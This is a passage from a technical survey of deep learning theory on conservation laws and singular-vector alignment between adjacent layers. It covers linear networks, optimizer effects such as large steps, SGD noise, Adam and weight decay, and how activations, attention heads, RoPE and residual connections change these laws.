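Ji and Telgarsky limit this accumulation by choosing steps small enough that each one lowers the loss by at least (η/2) times the squared norm of the full gradient. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the sum of η‖gradient‖² over all steps is at most twice the initial loss. They also keep η at or below 1, so the sum of η²‖gradient‖² has the same limit, no matter how long training lasts. In their alignment bound, finite steps add three times the initial loss to the numerator. Under their assumptions the initial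 logistic loss is at most ln 2, so a numerator of 2 becomes at most 4.08. The guaranteed alignment drops from 0.92 to about 0.84 at a top gain of 5, and from 0.995 to 0.990 at a top gain of 20.

For a three-layer network with the logistic loss, the formula caps the step size at about 1/29,000 when the largest layer norm reaches 5, and the cap shrinks further as the weights grow. The theorem shows that such small steps do not harm alignment, but it does not cover the larger, constant steps that people normally use.

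Large steps can actively reduce the imbalance. For two scalar weights and half the squared error, let r be the difference between the product and its target. The gradients are r w_2 and r w_1, and the update simplifies to

D(new) = (1 − η² r²) D

The imbalance shrinks whenever the error is nonzero and not too large, and it stops changing once the error is gone. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a target of 5. For that target, gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if η is below 0.2. At η = 0.1997, the weights oscillate for a while, and the imbalance falls until the oscillation dies out. At η = 0.2010, the oscillation never ends, and the imbalance goes to zero.

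Their theorem extends this to deeper linear networks that fit a target matrix. For a target gain m, it applies when the learning rate η is between 2/S and 2√2/S, where S = L m^(2−2/L) and L is the number of layers. For three layers and a target gain of 10, this range is about 0.031 to 0.044. If the last layer starts at zero and the others start at a small enough multiple of the identity, the gap between the last layer's squared gain and that of each of the other layers shrinks at each step.

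This result describes only how the singular values change, because with that start the singular vectors are aligned from the first step onward. Ghosh and colleagues leave open how the vectors align at such large learning rates. In their experiments with three-layer networks that started unaligned, with small random or orthogonal matrices in every layer but the last, the leading singular vectors of adjacent layers did align. However, those weights started at a scale of 0.01, so the small initialization alone could have caused the alignment, without the large steps.

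Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, which makes each step noisy. The conservation law still holds to first order in η, because the identity behind it holds for any set of examples, including a single batch. The noise affects the conserved quantity through the η² term, even near a minimum, where the average gradient vanishes but individual batch gradients do not.

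In an idealized case, this noise drives the layers toward balance. Suppose the network trains on one example at a time, and let u be the vector entering layer k and g the gradient with respect to the vector leaving layer k+1. Assume that u and g have the same dimension, are independent and have no preferred direction, and that the entries of u have variance 1. The η² term then averages to −η² E‖g‖² D_k, where E denotes the average over examples, so on average each step shrinks every entry of the imbalance by the same factor. If u and g have different dimensions, the noise instead drives the layers toward shared singular vectors with gains in a fixed ratio other than one. Real inputs and errors have preferred directions, though, and the resulting noise can create imbalance as well as remove it.

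### Flat minima

The shape of the loss around its minima also explains the effect of large steps. The sharpness of a minimum is the largest curvature of the loss there in any direction. Gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, so with larger steps it can settle only at flatter minima.

With two scalar weights and half the squared error as the loss, the sharpness at a minimum is w_1² + w_2². This equals √(D² + 4p²), where p is the product of the weights and D = w_1² − w_2² is their imbalance, so for a given product, any imbalance makes the minimum sharper. When the product is 2, equal weights give a sharpness of 4, while the earlier lopsided solution, with weights of 0.65 and 3.07, gives about 9.8. With a step size of 0.3, gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is below about 6.7, so it can settle at the equal-weight solution but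 not at the lopsided one.

With matrices, flatness has a narrower consequence, aligning one pair of singular vectors between adjacent layers. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020) proved this in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* for the flattest minima of linear networks with squared error, whitened inputs and hidden layers wide enough to represent any linear map. One left singular vector of each layer equals one right singular vector of the next, and these vectors form a single chain from input to output. The chain carries the signal that the whole network amplifies most. If a network with L layers amplifies this signal by σ, each layer amplifies it by σ^(1/L).

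The theorem's conclusion is weaker than layer alignment because it does not require the chain to follow the top singular vectors of the individual layers and does not match the remaining directions. Ghosh and colleagues proved that balanced minima are among the flattest when fitting a matrix, but not all of the flattest minima are balanced. Mulayoff and Michaeli describe the flattest minima in general as only "nearly balanced". Flatness therefore explains only one matched chain, and only when the step size is close to the largest at which training can settle.

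### Why Adam breaks the conservation law

Adam, the optimizer behind much of current practice, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so every entry of a weight matrix has its own step size. Let S_k be the matrix of these scaling factors, and let ∘ denote entry-by-entry multiplication. Leaving out the averaging of past gradients, conservation would now require

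W_{k+1}^T (S_{k+1} ∘ G_{k+1}) = (S_k ∘ G_k) W_k^T

This is false in general, even though W_{k+1}^T G_{k+1} = G_k W_k^T still holds. Each entry of these matrix products is a sum over several weights, and the scaling changes the terms by different amounts. Smaller steps do not help, because the failure appears at first order in η.

Two scalar weights show how Adam differs from gradient flow. Adam's first step moves every weight by almost exactly η, regardless of gradient size, and later steps move the weights at nearly equal speeds if the gradients change slowly. If two positive weights both need to grow, their difference w_2 − w_1 then stays nearly constant, whereas gradient flow conserves the imbalance w_2² − w_1². Starting from 0.1 and 0.5, the weights reach a product of 2 at about 1.23 and 1.63 under Adam, and the imbalance rises from 0.24 to 1.14. Gradient flow would have kept the imbalance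 at 0.24 and ended at 1.37 and 1.46. Under Adam, growth still brings the ratio of the weights closer to one, but more slowly than under gradient flow.

Adjacent layers can also align without balancing when each weight moves by a fixed amount according to the sign of its gradient. Suppose the network trains on a single example, with u the input to layer k and g the gradient at the output of layer k+1. The update to layer k then has the signs of W_{k+1}^T g as its output direction, and the update to layer k+1 has the signs of W_k u as its input direction. Once its accumulated updates dominate layer k, W_k u points along layer k's output direction, up to sign, so the updates to layer k+1 have a matching input direction. With many examples, the factors that scale the gradient entries vary in more complicated ways, and this argument no longer guarantees a match.

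The form of weight decay also affects whether the layers become balanced. If the penalty is part of the loss that Adam minimizes, any point where the full gradient vanishes satisfies G_k = −λW_k for every layer. Substituting this into the identity gives W_{k+1}^T W_{k+1} = W_k W_k^T, so the layers are balanced at any such point, regardless of how the optimizer reached it. AdamW instead shrinks the weights directly, without rescaling the decay term. At its resting points, the rescaled gradient equals −λW_k, so the substitution no longer yields balance. Lee's small networks, trained with AdamW, still reached cosines near 1 between their top singular vectors, so the strongest directions can match without the conservation law or exact balance.

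## Networks with several outputs: learning one mode at a time

Each layer of a network with one output ends up with one important direction, but a network with several outputs has several modes to learn, and they can interfere with each other as they grow. Alignment is useful to theorists because it can remove this interference, so that each mode follows its own equation with an exact solution. This requires strong assumptions about the initial weights and sometimes about the data.

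### Aligning the layers with the data

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analyzed a two-layer linear network trained with squared error on whitened inputs. Let the columns of X be the n training inputs and the columns of Y the targets. Since the inputs are whitened, everything the network has to learn is in the input-output correlation matrix:

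C = Y X^T / n = U S V^T

Each singular value s of C is the target strength of one mode, which links an input direction (a column of V) to an output direction (a column of U). Saxe and colleagues start the network at

W_1 = R A V^T and W_2 = U B R^T

where A and B are diagonal and R is any orthonormal matrix. Because R appears in both formulas, the layers are aligned with each other. The outer singular vectors are those of C, so the network is also aligned with the data.

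These two properties are independent. Balancing two layers, for example, aligns them with each other without using the data, but aligning them with the data requires knowing C. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) notes that a standard random initialization provides neither property.

With this start, gradient flow gives

τ dW_1/dt = W_2^T (C − W_2 W_1) = R B (S − BA) V^T

Here τ is one over the step size, so time counts training steps. The matrix between R and V^T is diagonal, so the singular vectors of W_1 stay fixed and only its gains change. The same holds for W_2. If a mode has gain a in the first layer and b in the second, then

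τ da/dt = b (s − ab) and τ db/dt = a (s − ab)

No other mode appears in these equations. Let u = ab be the mode's overall strength. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If the two gains start equal they stay equal, and this becomes

τ du/dt = 2u (s − u)

### Why strong modes come first

The solution is an S-shaped curve. While u is small, the mode grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, and it levels off as it approaches s. A mode that starts at u_0 reaches half its target strength at

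t = (τ / 2s) ln((s − u_0) / u_0)

Suppose two modes start at strength 0.01 and have target strengths of 4 and 1. The stronger mode is half learned at about 0.75τ and the weaker one at about 2.30τ, which is about 750 and 2,300 steps with a step size of 0.001. At about 0.75τ, the weaker mode has reached only 0.043. The stronger mode is almost fully learned by the time the weaker one is half learned.

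A strong mode learns faster because each layer's gradient is the remaining error times the other layer's gain. At the start the gains are equal, but the strong mode's error is four times larger, so its gains grow faster, which increases its gradients.

In a network with N weight matrices, aligned in the same way and with equal gains, the equation becomes

τ du/dt = N u^(2−2/N) (s − u)

With two layers, a small mode grows at a constant percentage rate. With three, the percentage rate is proportional to u^(1/3), so a mode that gets ahead grows faster and faster while the others hardly change. The table shows this effect for the same two target strengths.

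| Weight matrices | Initial strength | Strong mode half learned | Weak mode half learned | Weak mode's strength when the strong one is half learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.75τ | 2.30τ | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.03τ | 3.77τ | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 1.32τ | 4.61τ | 0.0014 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 5.25τ | 20.7τ | 0.00023 |

In the last row, the weak mode has only about doubled by the time the strong mode is half learned, whereas with two layers and the same start, it has grown 14-fold by that point.

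The effect of depth does not require alignment with the data. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, found the same exponent, 2 − 2/N, for the singular values of the product matrix when the layers are balanced. They connect this exponent to a preference for low-rank solutions. They also trained linear networks to fill in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5. When few entries were given, networks with three or four layers recovered the matrix much better than two-layer networks.

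The order of learning also depends on the layers' initial weights and on the optimizer. If all the modes start with the same large imbalance, λ = b² − a², then a² + b² stays close to |λ|, and every mode approaches its target at about the same rate, |λ|/τ. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, derived the full transition from S-shaped learning curves at λ = 0 to exponential ones at large |λ|.

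*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about spectral gradient descent, an idealized form of the optimizer Muon. This method sets every nonzero singular value of each gradient matrix to one, so all unfinished modes gain strength at the same speed. If every gain starts at 0.1 and grows by 1 per unit of time, the mode with target strength 1 now finishes first, after 0.9 units, and the mode with target strength 4 finishes after 1.9.

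### When the singular vectors can stay fixed

Whitened inputs guarantee that a suitable start exists, but real inputs are rarely white. Radhakrishnan and colleagues asked which data sets allow a linear network to learn without any change in its singular vectors. They require a start from which gradient descent reaches zero error with the layers aligned at every step and the singular vectors at the hidden layers fixed. For three or more square layers and squared loss, they proved that such a start exists if and only if one pair of orthonormal matrices U and V makes both of these matrices diagonal:

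U^T Y X^T V and V^T X X^T V

To see why, write the gradient of each layer in the coordinates of its own singular vectors. For an aligned network, it is a product of diagonal gain matrices with one other factor in the middle:

U^T Y X^T V − (Σ_N ⋯ Σ_1) V^T X X^T V

Off-diagonal entries in this factor would rotate the singular vectors at the next step. The gains change during training but the data matrices do not, so the off-diagonal entries of the two terms cannot keep canceling. The singular vectors therefore stay fixed only if each term is diagonal. Conversely, if both terms are diagonal and the network starts with U and V as its outer singular vectors, training changes only its gains.

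Geometrically, the condition requires that the columns of V be principal directions of the inputs and that the target map send them to perpendicular output directions. Suppose the inputs have variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the target map sends the first axis to (1, 0) and the second to (1, 1). These outputs are 45 degrees apart, so no choice of U and V satisfies the condition.

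Autoencoding always qualifies because Y = X, so the principal directions of the inputs serve as both U and V. Matrix factorization also always qualifies because X is the identity, which makes every direction a principal direction, so the singular vectors of Y work. Whitened inputs qualify for the same reason. For networks with a single output, Radhakrishnan and colleagues showed that a suitable initialization exists for any data on which gradient descent reaches zero loss. All layers start with rank one and matched singular vectors, and the only direction that changes during training is the first layer's input direction.

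Multi-class classification generally fails the condition, because the principal directions of a set of images need not have perpendicular effects on the class scores. The condition may still hold approximately. Saxe and colleagues had arrived at the same requirement while studying when pretraining a network as an autoencoder helps. They checked it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and found that V^T X X^T V was approximately diagonal.

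Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested exact invariance in networks with two hidden layers. Besides the small regression on random data, they trained a network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 64 units on 256 linearly separable MNIST images. They compared corresponding singular vectors between adjacent layers, and each layer's singular vectors with their initial values. Training did not preserve alignment under either squared error or cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. But their measure averages over corresponding singular vectors, so it could be low even if the strongest ones matched well.

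### Convolutional and other constrained layers

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so its matrix has far fewer free parameters than entries. For example, a 3 × 3 filter acting on a 4 × 4 image gives a 16 × 16 matrix with nine free parameters. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that training the filter is equivalent to computing the gradient for the full matrix and then projecting it onto the matrices that a filter can produce. The full gradient might preserve alignment, but projecting it generally changes its singular vectors.

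The impossibility theorem concerns k × k layers restricted to an r-dimensional linear space. If r < k − 1 and there are at least k training examples, a network that fits the data exactly cannot be aligned unless every layer is a multiple of the identity. This holds for all but a negligible fraction of data sets.

The proof counts free parameters. An aligned network that fits the data must have the singular vectors of the target map in its first and last layers. In 16 dimensions, a complete set of left singular vectors has 120 free parameters. The filter supplies nine. Repeated gains leave some vectors free to rotate, which adds at most 105 more unless all 16 gains are equal. A 3 × 3 filter with zero padding has equal gains only if it multiplies the image by a constant. In all other cases the total is at most 114, so these layers cannot supply the singular vectors that most targets require.

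The theorem covers only generic data, which limits how it applies to convolutional networks. A generic linear map on 16 pixels has 256 free entries, so fitting it exactly would take at least 29 layers with nine parameters each. Any target that a shallower convolutional network can fit is therefore not generic. Some of these targets have aligned solutions. For example, a filter that is symmetric about its center gives a symmetric matrix, and two layers with the same such filter are aligned under the unsorted, signed definition. The theorem also doesn't rule out a partial match, the kind researchers look for in trained convolutional networks.

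Two experiments tested networks outside the theorem's conditions. One network factorized a 4 × 4 matrix using Toeplitz layers, whose entries are constant along each diagonal. Each layer has seven free parameters, more than the theorem allows. The other was a linear convolutional network trained to reproduce a single MNIST image, far less data than the theorem requires. Training did not preserve alignment in either network. These are only two examples, but they suggest that constrained layers lose alignment in more cases than the theorem covers.

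### Staying aligned while the vectors rotate

The conservation law keeps balanced layers aligned for any data. The condition on the data is consistent with this law because Radhakrishnan and colleagues also require the singular vectors to stay fixed.

The two-dimensional example that failed their condition shows how both results can hold. While the network's outputs are near zero, the gradient favors the strongest input direction of the correlation matrix, which lies about 15 degrees from the first axis. The trained network's strongest input direction must match that of the target map, at about 58 degrees, so the outer singular vectors must rotate during training. The proof shows that, in a network with three or more square layers, they cannot rotate if the layers stay aligned and the hidden singular vectors are fixed. In a balanced network, the hidden vectors also rotate, and the layers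 stay aligned.

For two layers, Dominé and colleagues express this in a formula. If the imbalance is a multiple of the identity and the product W_2 W_1 has full rank, then at every time t

W_1(t) = R(t) S_1(t) V(t)^T and W_2(t) = U(t) S_2(t) R(t)^T

The hidden basis R(t) can rotate, but both layers always share it.

When the data condition fails, the modes no longer follow separate scalar equations with fixed directions, but this is not evidence that adjacent layers become unaligned.

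### Solving the dynamics without data alignment

Braun, Dominé and colleagues, in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (2022), solved the two-layer case for networks that are balanced but not aligned with the data, still assuming whitened inputs and full rank. They follow the products W_1^T W_1, W_2 W_2^T and W_2 W_1 rather than each layer. Together, these products obey a matrix equation with a known solution. They do not depend on the choice of hidden basis, so the solution does not need to track how that basis rotates.

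Their solution shows how the modes separate. In an example with two modes of target strengths 4 and 1, the network's product matrix, written in the coordinates of the data's singular vectors, starts with 0.01 in both diagonal entries and 0.005 in both off-diagonal entries. The off-diagonal entries connect the input direction of one mode to the output direction of the other, so they must shrink to zero. Initially, the network's strongest direction lies halfway between the two modes.

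According to the solution, the off-diagonal entries grow about 20-fold, to a peak of 0.106 at about 0.8τ, when the strong mode is roughly 60% learned, before falling to zero. If all the initial entries are 100 times smaller, the peak is about 0.019. Small initial weights therefore make the separate mode equations a good approximation even without alignment to the data. Saxe and colleagues had seen this in simulations, where networks with small random weights closely followed the predicted curves for individual modes.

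Dominé and colleagues extended the exact solution to layers whose imbalance is any multiple λ of the identity. The sign of λ determines which layer learns the structure of the task. If |λ| is large, the layer with larger weights acts almost like a scaled identity, and the layer with smaller weights adapts to the data. The layers can still be aligned with each other in this case, but only one has gains that reflect the task.

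Random starting directions also allow an exact description in high dimensions. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) set the second layer to zero and give the first layer equal gains of √(2ρ) along random directions. If ρ is small, the product's singular directions align with the data before its singular values grow, as in the single-output case. If the hidden layer is also wide enough, the network has learned the singular values above ln(1/ρ)/(2t) by time t. For ρ = 10^−8, the limiting formula gives a threshold of 2 at t = 4.6 and 1 at t = 9.2.

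The network learns the modes from strongest to weakest, as in the aligned theory, but its weights don't have to start aligned. In simulations with 500 inputs, the alignment and loss curves approached the predicted limits as the initial weights became smaller. The result still depends on whitened inputs and equal initial gains.

### Recent theories that assume alignment

Theorists still often assume that a network's layers start out aligned, and how much this matters depends on the problem. In *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, Wang and Pehlevan (2025) make this assumption to study diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The layers of their deep linear version start aligned with each other and with the principal directions of the data.

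Denoising satisfies Radhakrishnan and colleagues' condition for any data set. If the clean data have covariance matrix K and the noise has variance σ², the noisy inputs have covariance K + σ²I, and their correlation with the clean targets is K. The principal directions of the data diagonalize both matrices. Training therefore preserves the alignment, although initial alignment is still an assumption of the theory.

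Wang and Pehlevan find that the time to learn a mode is roughly inversely proportional to its variance. A mode with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long, so the network learns fine detail last. They confirmed this order experimentally in nonlinear MLP denoisers. In convolutional denoisers, many modes emerged almost simultaneously, so the theory for aligned, fully connected layers does not apply to them.

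In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) study the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues measure curvature. They similarly assume that the layers start balanced, the inputs are whitened, and the target has the same singular vectors as the initial network. The singular vectors then stay constant, and only the gains change. If all the nonzero target strengths are equal and the gains start close together, the nonzero curvatures late in training form two groups, with values in one about N times those in the other for an N-layer network. Simulations with two to seven layers closely matched this ratio.

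This result depends more on balance between the layers than on initial alignment with the data. If a linear network fits its target exactly, the product of its weight matrices has the target's singular vectors, whatever its initial directions were. If the layers are also balanced, they end with equal gains, which produces the factor of N. Starting from aligned weights mainly makes the path to that solution easy to calculate.

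## What nonlinearities, attention and residual connections change

The conservation law of deep linear networks requires that no nonlinear function acts between adjacent weight matrices and that each layer's only input is the previous layer's output. Most pairs of adjacent weight matrices in practical networks violate at least one of these conditions. How much of the law still holds for a pair depends on how freely the two matrices can change without changing the function the network computes.

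### Symmetry as the source of conservation laws

Let the vector θ contain all the weights. Suppose that for some fixed matrix A, replacing θ with e^(εA) θ leaves the network's function unchanged for every small ε. The loss is then constant in the direction Aθ, so the gradient is perpendicular to that direction. Since gradient flow moves along the negative gradient,

(dθ/dt)^T A θ = 0

If A is symmetric, the left side is half the rate of change of θ^T A θ, which therefore stays constant. If A is antisymmetric, the transformation is a rotation and θ^T A θ is zero for all weights, so the symmetry gives no conservation law. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) notes this exception and relates the general result to Noether's theorem, which derives conserved quantities in physics from continuous symmetries.

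Where two linear layers meet at width d, any invertible change of basis leaves their product unchanged, which gives d² degrees of freedom. Only the d(d+1)/2 symmetric ones determine the entries of the imbalance D_k. The remaining d(d−1)/2 are rotations.

A ReLU between the layers rules out most of these changes. According to a result cited in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), ReLU allows only reordering of the units and positive rescaling of each one. Reordering is not continuous, so it gives no law. Rescaling works because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for positive c: multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels out. Each unit i therefore has one conserved number, the i-th diagonal entry of the imbalance:

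‖column i of W_{k+1}‖² − ‖row i of W_k‖² = constant

Du and colleagues derived this law, and summing it over the units gives the norm law they tested. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) explain in *Transformative or Conservative?* that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, these per-unit quantities are essentially the only smooth ones that stay constant for every data set. A hidden layer of 256 units has 256 of them, compared with 32,896 at a linear junction of the same width. In a convolutional ReLU block, they found one per hidden channel.

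These numbers do not force the singular vectors to match. Suppose two layers meet at two ReLU units, with

W_k W_k^T = [5, 4; 4, 5] and W_{k+1}^T W_{k+1} = [5, −4; −4, 5]

where semicolons separate rows. Both layers have gains 3 and 1, and both units are perfectly balanced. But the first layer writes most strongly along (1, 1), and the second layer reads most strongly along (1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. Weight decay shrinks the per-unit differences to zero, as it does the full imbalance at a linear junction, but it could leave this pair exactly as misaligned as it is.

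A ReLU layer can still behave partly like a linear one. The off-diagonal entry of the imbalance for two units stays constant as long as the same training examples activate both. The ReLU then either passes both values unchanged or sets both to zero on each example, so the linear identity still holds for that pair. Examples that activate only one of the units break the identity.

*Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon* (Le and Jegelka, 2022) applies this idea to units that are active on every training example. It extends Ji and Telgarsky's theorem to ReLU networks whose last few layers are linear. Those last layers approach rank one under the exponential or logistic loss, assuming that the weights converge in direction. The paper also shows that the full weight matrices of ReLU layers need not approach rank one.

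### GELU and SwiGLU layers

Many transformers use smoother activation functions than ReLU, such as the GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 more than doubles the output, from 0.84 to 1.95, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor no longer leaves the network's output unchanged. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* that an MLP with one hidden layer and GELU units has no conserved quantities except trivial constants. The same is true of the SiLU, which multiplies z by the logistic function of z.

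The ReLU law can still hold approximately for a GELU unit. On a single example, the difference between the unit's squared outgoing and incoming weights changes at a rate proportional to z²φ(z), where z is the unit's pre-activation and φ is the standard normal density. This factor peaks at 0.29 when z is about ±1.4 and falls to 0.002 at ±4, so the law fails mainly on examples where z is moderately close to zero.

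A SwiGLU layer has two input matrices, the gate and up projections, and one output matrix, the down projection. Each hidden unit applies the SiLU to its gate value and multiplies the result by its up value. Since the product is linear in the up value, rescaling a unit's up weights by c and its down weights by 1/c leaves the layer's output unchanged. Tran and colleagues prove that the resulting differences between each unit's squared down and up weights are the only conserved quantities, and none of them involve the gate weights. Like the ReLU law, these differences constrain the sizes of individual units' weights but leave the matrices' singular vectors free, so conservation alone gives no reason to expect the up and down projections to align.

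### Inside an attention head

An attention head does have a linear junction between W_V and W_O. W_Q and W_K form another, because the scores depend on them only through W_Q^T W_K. The softmax function, which turns scores into attention weights, acts only afterwards. Under gradient flow, two matrices therefore stay constant:

W_Q W_Q^T − W_K W_K^T and W_O^T W_O − W_V W_V^T

An attention head has two conservation laws. The first compares the left singular vectors of W_Q and W_K, since both matrices map into the small space where the head takes dot products. The second is the usual imbalance between adjacent layers, which compares the left singular vectors of W_V with the right singular vectors of W_O. Marcotte and colleagues proved that a single head has no other conservation laws, except at some degenerate weights, and Tran and colleagues extended this result to several heads.

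In many models, several query heads share one key matrix. Kim (2026) notes in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that the query heads in such a group can only be rescaled together. The conserved matrix becomes the sum of W_Q W_Q^T over the group, minus W_K W_K^T. Even exact balance would therefore not make any single query head match the key matrix.

Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) weaken the query-key law much further. They divide a head's space into planes and rotate the query and key within each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position. A change of basis then preserves the scores only if it commutes with all these rotations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) derives that this leaves one rotation and one positive rescaling per plane when the planes rotate at different speeds. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts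 Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) arrives at the same set of changes.

The rotations give no conservation law, so each plane has one conserved quantity: the squared norm of its two rows in W_Q minus that of its two rows in W_K. Tran and colleagues prove that RoPE leaves no other conservation laws for the query and key matrices. These matrices can therefore lose their shared singular vectors during training even if they start balanced. RoPE does not rotate the value vectors, so the law for W_V and W_O still holds in full. Position encodings added to the token vectors before attention leave both the query-key and value-output laws intact.

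Query-key normalization removes the link between W_Q and W_K. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes a version in which each head divides its query and key vectors by their root mean squares and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) shows that the scores then no longer depend on the magnitude of the token vectors, apart from the effect of a small constant added for numerical stability. For the same reason, they do not depend on the overall scale of W_Q or W_K. The gradient with respect to each matrix is therefore perpendicular to that matrix. Under gradient flow, ‖W_Q‖² and ‖W_K‖² each stay constant, but neither law relates the directions of one matrix to those of the other.

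The table compares the junctions at a width of 128, a common size for attention heads.

| Junction | Continuous changes that preserve the function | Conserved numbers at width 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers, or W_V and W_O | Any invertible change of basis | 8,256 |
| W_Q and W_K without RoPE | Any invertible change of basis | 8,256 |
| W_Q and W_K with RoPE | One rotation and one rescaling per plane | 64 |
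| W_Q and W_K with normalization | Separate rescaling of each matrix | 2, plus some for the learned gains |
| ReLU layers | Rescaling of each unit | 128 |
| SwiGLU, up and down projections | Rescaling of each unit | 128 |
| GELU layers | None | 0 |

The same symmetries limit what alignment inside a head can show. Without RoPE, a change of basis can alter the angles between the singular vectors of W_Q and W_K without changing any attention score. Yao and colleagues conclude that cosines measured in query or key space depend on the particular weights, not just on the function the model computes.

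### Weight decay in attention layers

As in a deep linear network, the conserved matrices inside an attention head are large at standard random initialization, and weight decay shrinks them exponentially under gradient flow. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) shows that the penalty on the two factors then quickly becomes equivalent to a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product, which favors low-rank products.

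Experiments tested the theory with AdamW, for which it gives no exact guarantee. In a two-layer attention-only transformer trained to recall which token had followed another earlier in a sequence, the difference between W_O^T W_O and W_V W_V^T shrank toward zero, and it shrank faster with stronger weight decay. In a language model with 125 million parameters, stronger weight decay on the attention layers also lowered the rank of both products.

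The size of the effect at common settings is less certain. Kobayashi and colleagues found a noticeable drop in rank at the usual weight decay of 0.1. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), which uses a more recent training setup, reports that the products are nearly full-rank at 0.1 and that the rank of the query-key product drops by about half at 1.0.

Kobayashi and colleagues examined the published weights of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In the first head of each layer, the rows of W_Q mostly had the same norms as the corresponding rows of W_K, and the rows of W_V mostly had the same norms as the corresponding columns of W_O. Half the sum of the squared weights in a pair of matrices also nearly equaled the sum of the singular values of their product, as it would if the pair were balanced.

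This is good evidence that the matrices have similar sizes, but weaker evidence that their singular vectors match. Each matrix maps 4,096 dimensions to 128 or back. Two unrelated random matrices of that shape and equal scale would also have nearly equal row norms, and they would miss the second equality by only about 1%. The comparison is stronger evidence of matching singular vectors when the row norms within a matrix differ widely. Because the rows are nearly perpendicular, widely differing norms put the singular vectors close to the coordinate axes, so matching norms imply matching singular vectors.

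Kim's audit of eight public models also measures only matrix norms. Scaling one matrix of each pair by a factor between 0.837 and 1.077, and the other by the inverse of that factor, equalized their norms, so the norms of paired matrices differed by at most about 30%.

### Across a residual connection

A residual connection adds a block's input x to its output g(x). Marcotte and colleagues prove that this does not affect the conservation laws inside the block, because x + g(x) depends on the block's weights in the same way as g(x).

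Between blocks, the residual connection removes the symmetry. Let U be the output matrix of one block and V the input matrix of the next, so that the second block computes V(x + Uh), where x is the first block's input and h is that block's hidden vector. Replacing U with PU and V with VP^{-1} preserves VUh but changes Vx to VP^{-1}x. For residual ReLU networks, Marcotte and colleagues prove under mild conditions that no conserved quantity depends only on U and V.

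Changing the basis of the entire residual stream can still preserve the function. In a transformer without normalization layers, multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by P and every matrix that reads from it by P^{-1}, including the embedding at the start and the unembedding at the end. The symmetry argument then gives one conserved matrix for the whole network:

Σ_writers W W^T − Σ_readers W^T W = constant

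This law constrains only the totals, so one block's strongest output directions need not match the input directions of the next block or any other single block. Current transformers normalize the length of the stream before each block, which removes the matrix law because normalization commutes with rotations but not with general changes of basis.

The conservation laws within blocks hold approximately in ordinary training. Marcotte and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on small images with stochastic gradient descent for 50 steps, at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.005. The drift in the conserved quantity grew with the square of the learning rate, as their theory predicts. Tran and colleagues found the same scaling in vision transformers and in language models with RoPE and SwiGLU layers. For a fixed product of learning rate and number of steps, the drift is then proportional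 to the learning rate. Both groups used plain stochastic gradient descent, so the results do not carry over to Adam.

### Layers that share class means

Conservation laws put few constraints on singular vectors across a nonlinearity, so several theories are based on other possible reasons why adjacent layers might share them. In classification, the average hidden vector of each class is a natural candidate. When training continues long after a classifier fits its training data, the hidden vectors of each class often gather around their average, an effect called neural collapse.

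In *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*, Garrod and Keating (2026) analyze a simplified classifier in which this happens in every layer. They assume that the early part of the network can produce any hidden vectors, so they optimize those vectors directly, together with the weights of the later layers. The loss is the squared error plus weight decay on the weights and the hidden vectors. If the layers are linear and at least as wide as the number of classes, and weight decay is below a threshold, then at the global minimum the vectors of each class coincide and the class means at every layer are perpendicular to each other.

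Garrod and Keating calculate the gradient of the squared error at this minimum. Since weight decay must cancel it exactly, the gradient also determines the weights:

W_k = a Σ_c m_c^(k+1) (m_c^(k))^T

Here m_c^(k) is the mean vector of class c at the input of layer k, scaled to length one, and a is a positive number. This expression is already an SVD. The right singular vectors of layer k are the scaled class means at its input. Its left singular vectors are the scaled class means at the input of layer k+1, which are also the right singular vectors of layer k+1.

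Suppose there are 10 classes with 100 examples each, three linear layers and a weight decay coefficient of 0.003. Every layer then has 10 nonzero gains, all equal to about 1.73. The length of each class mean grows from 0.17 entering the first layer to 0.30, 0.52 and 0.90 at the output, where the target is 1.

Because the gains are equal, the theory predicts only that adjacent layers share a space with one dimension per class, not that their individual singular vectors match. This shared space is unsurprising in the linear model, since weight decay balances adjacent linear layers at any minimum. The new result is that the shared directions correspond to the class means.

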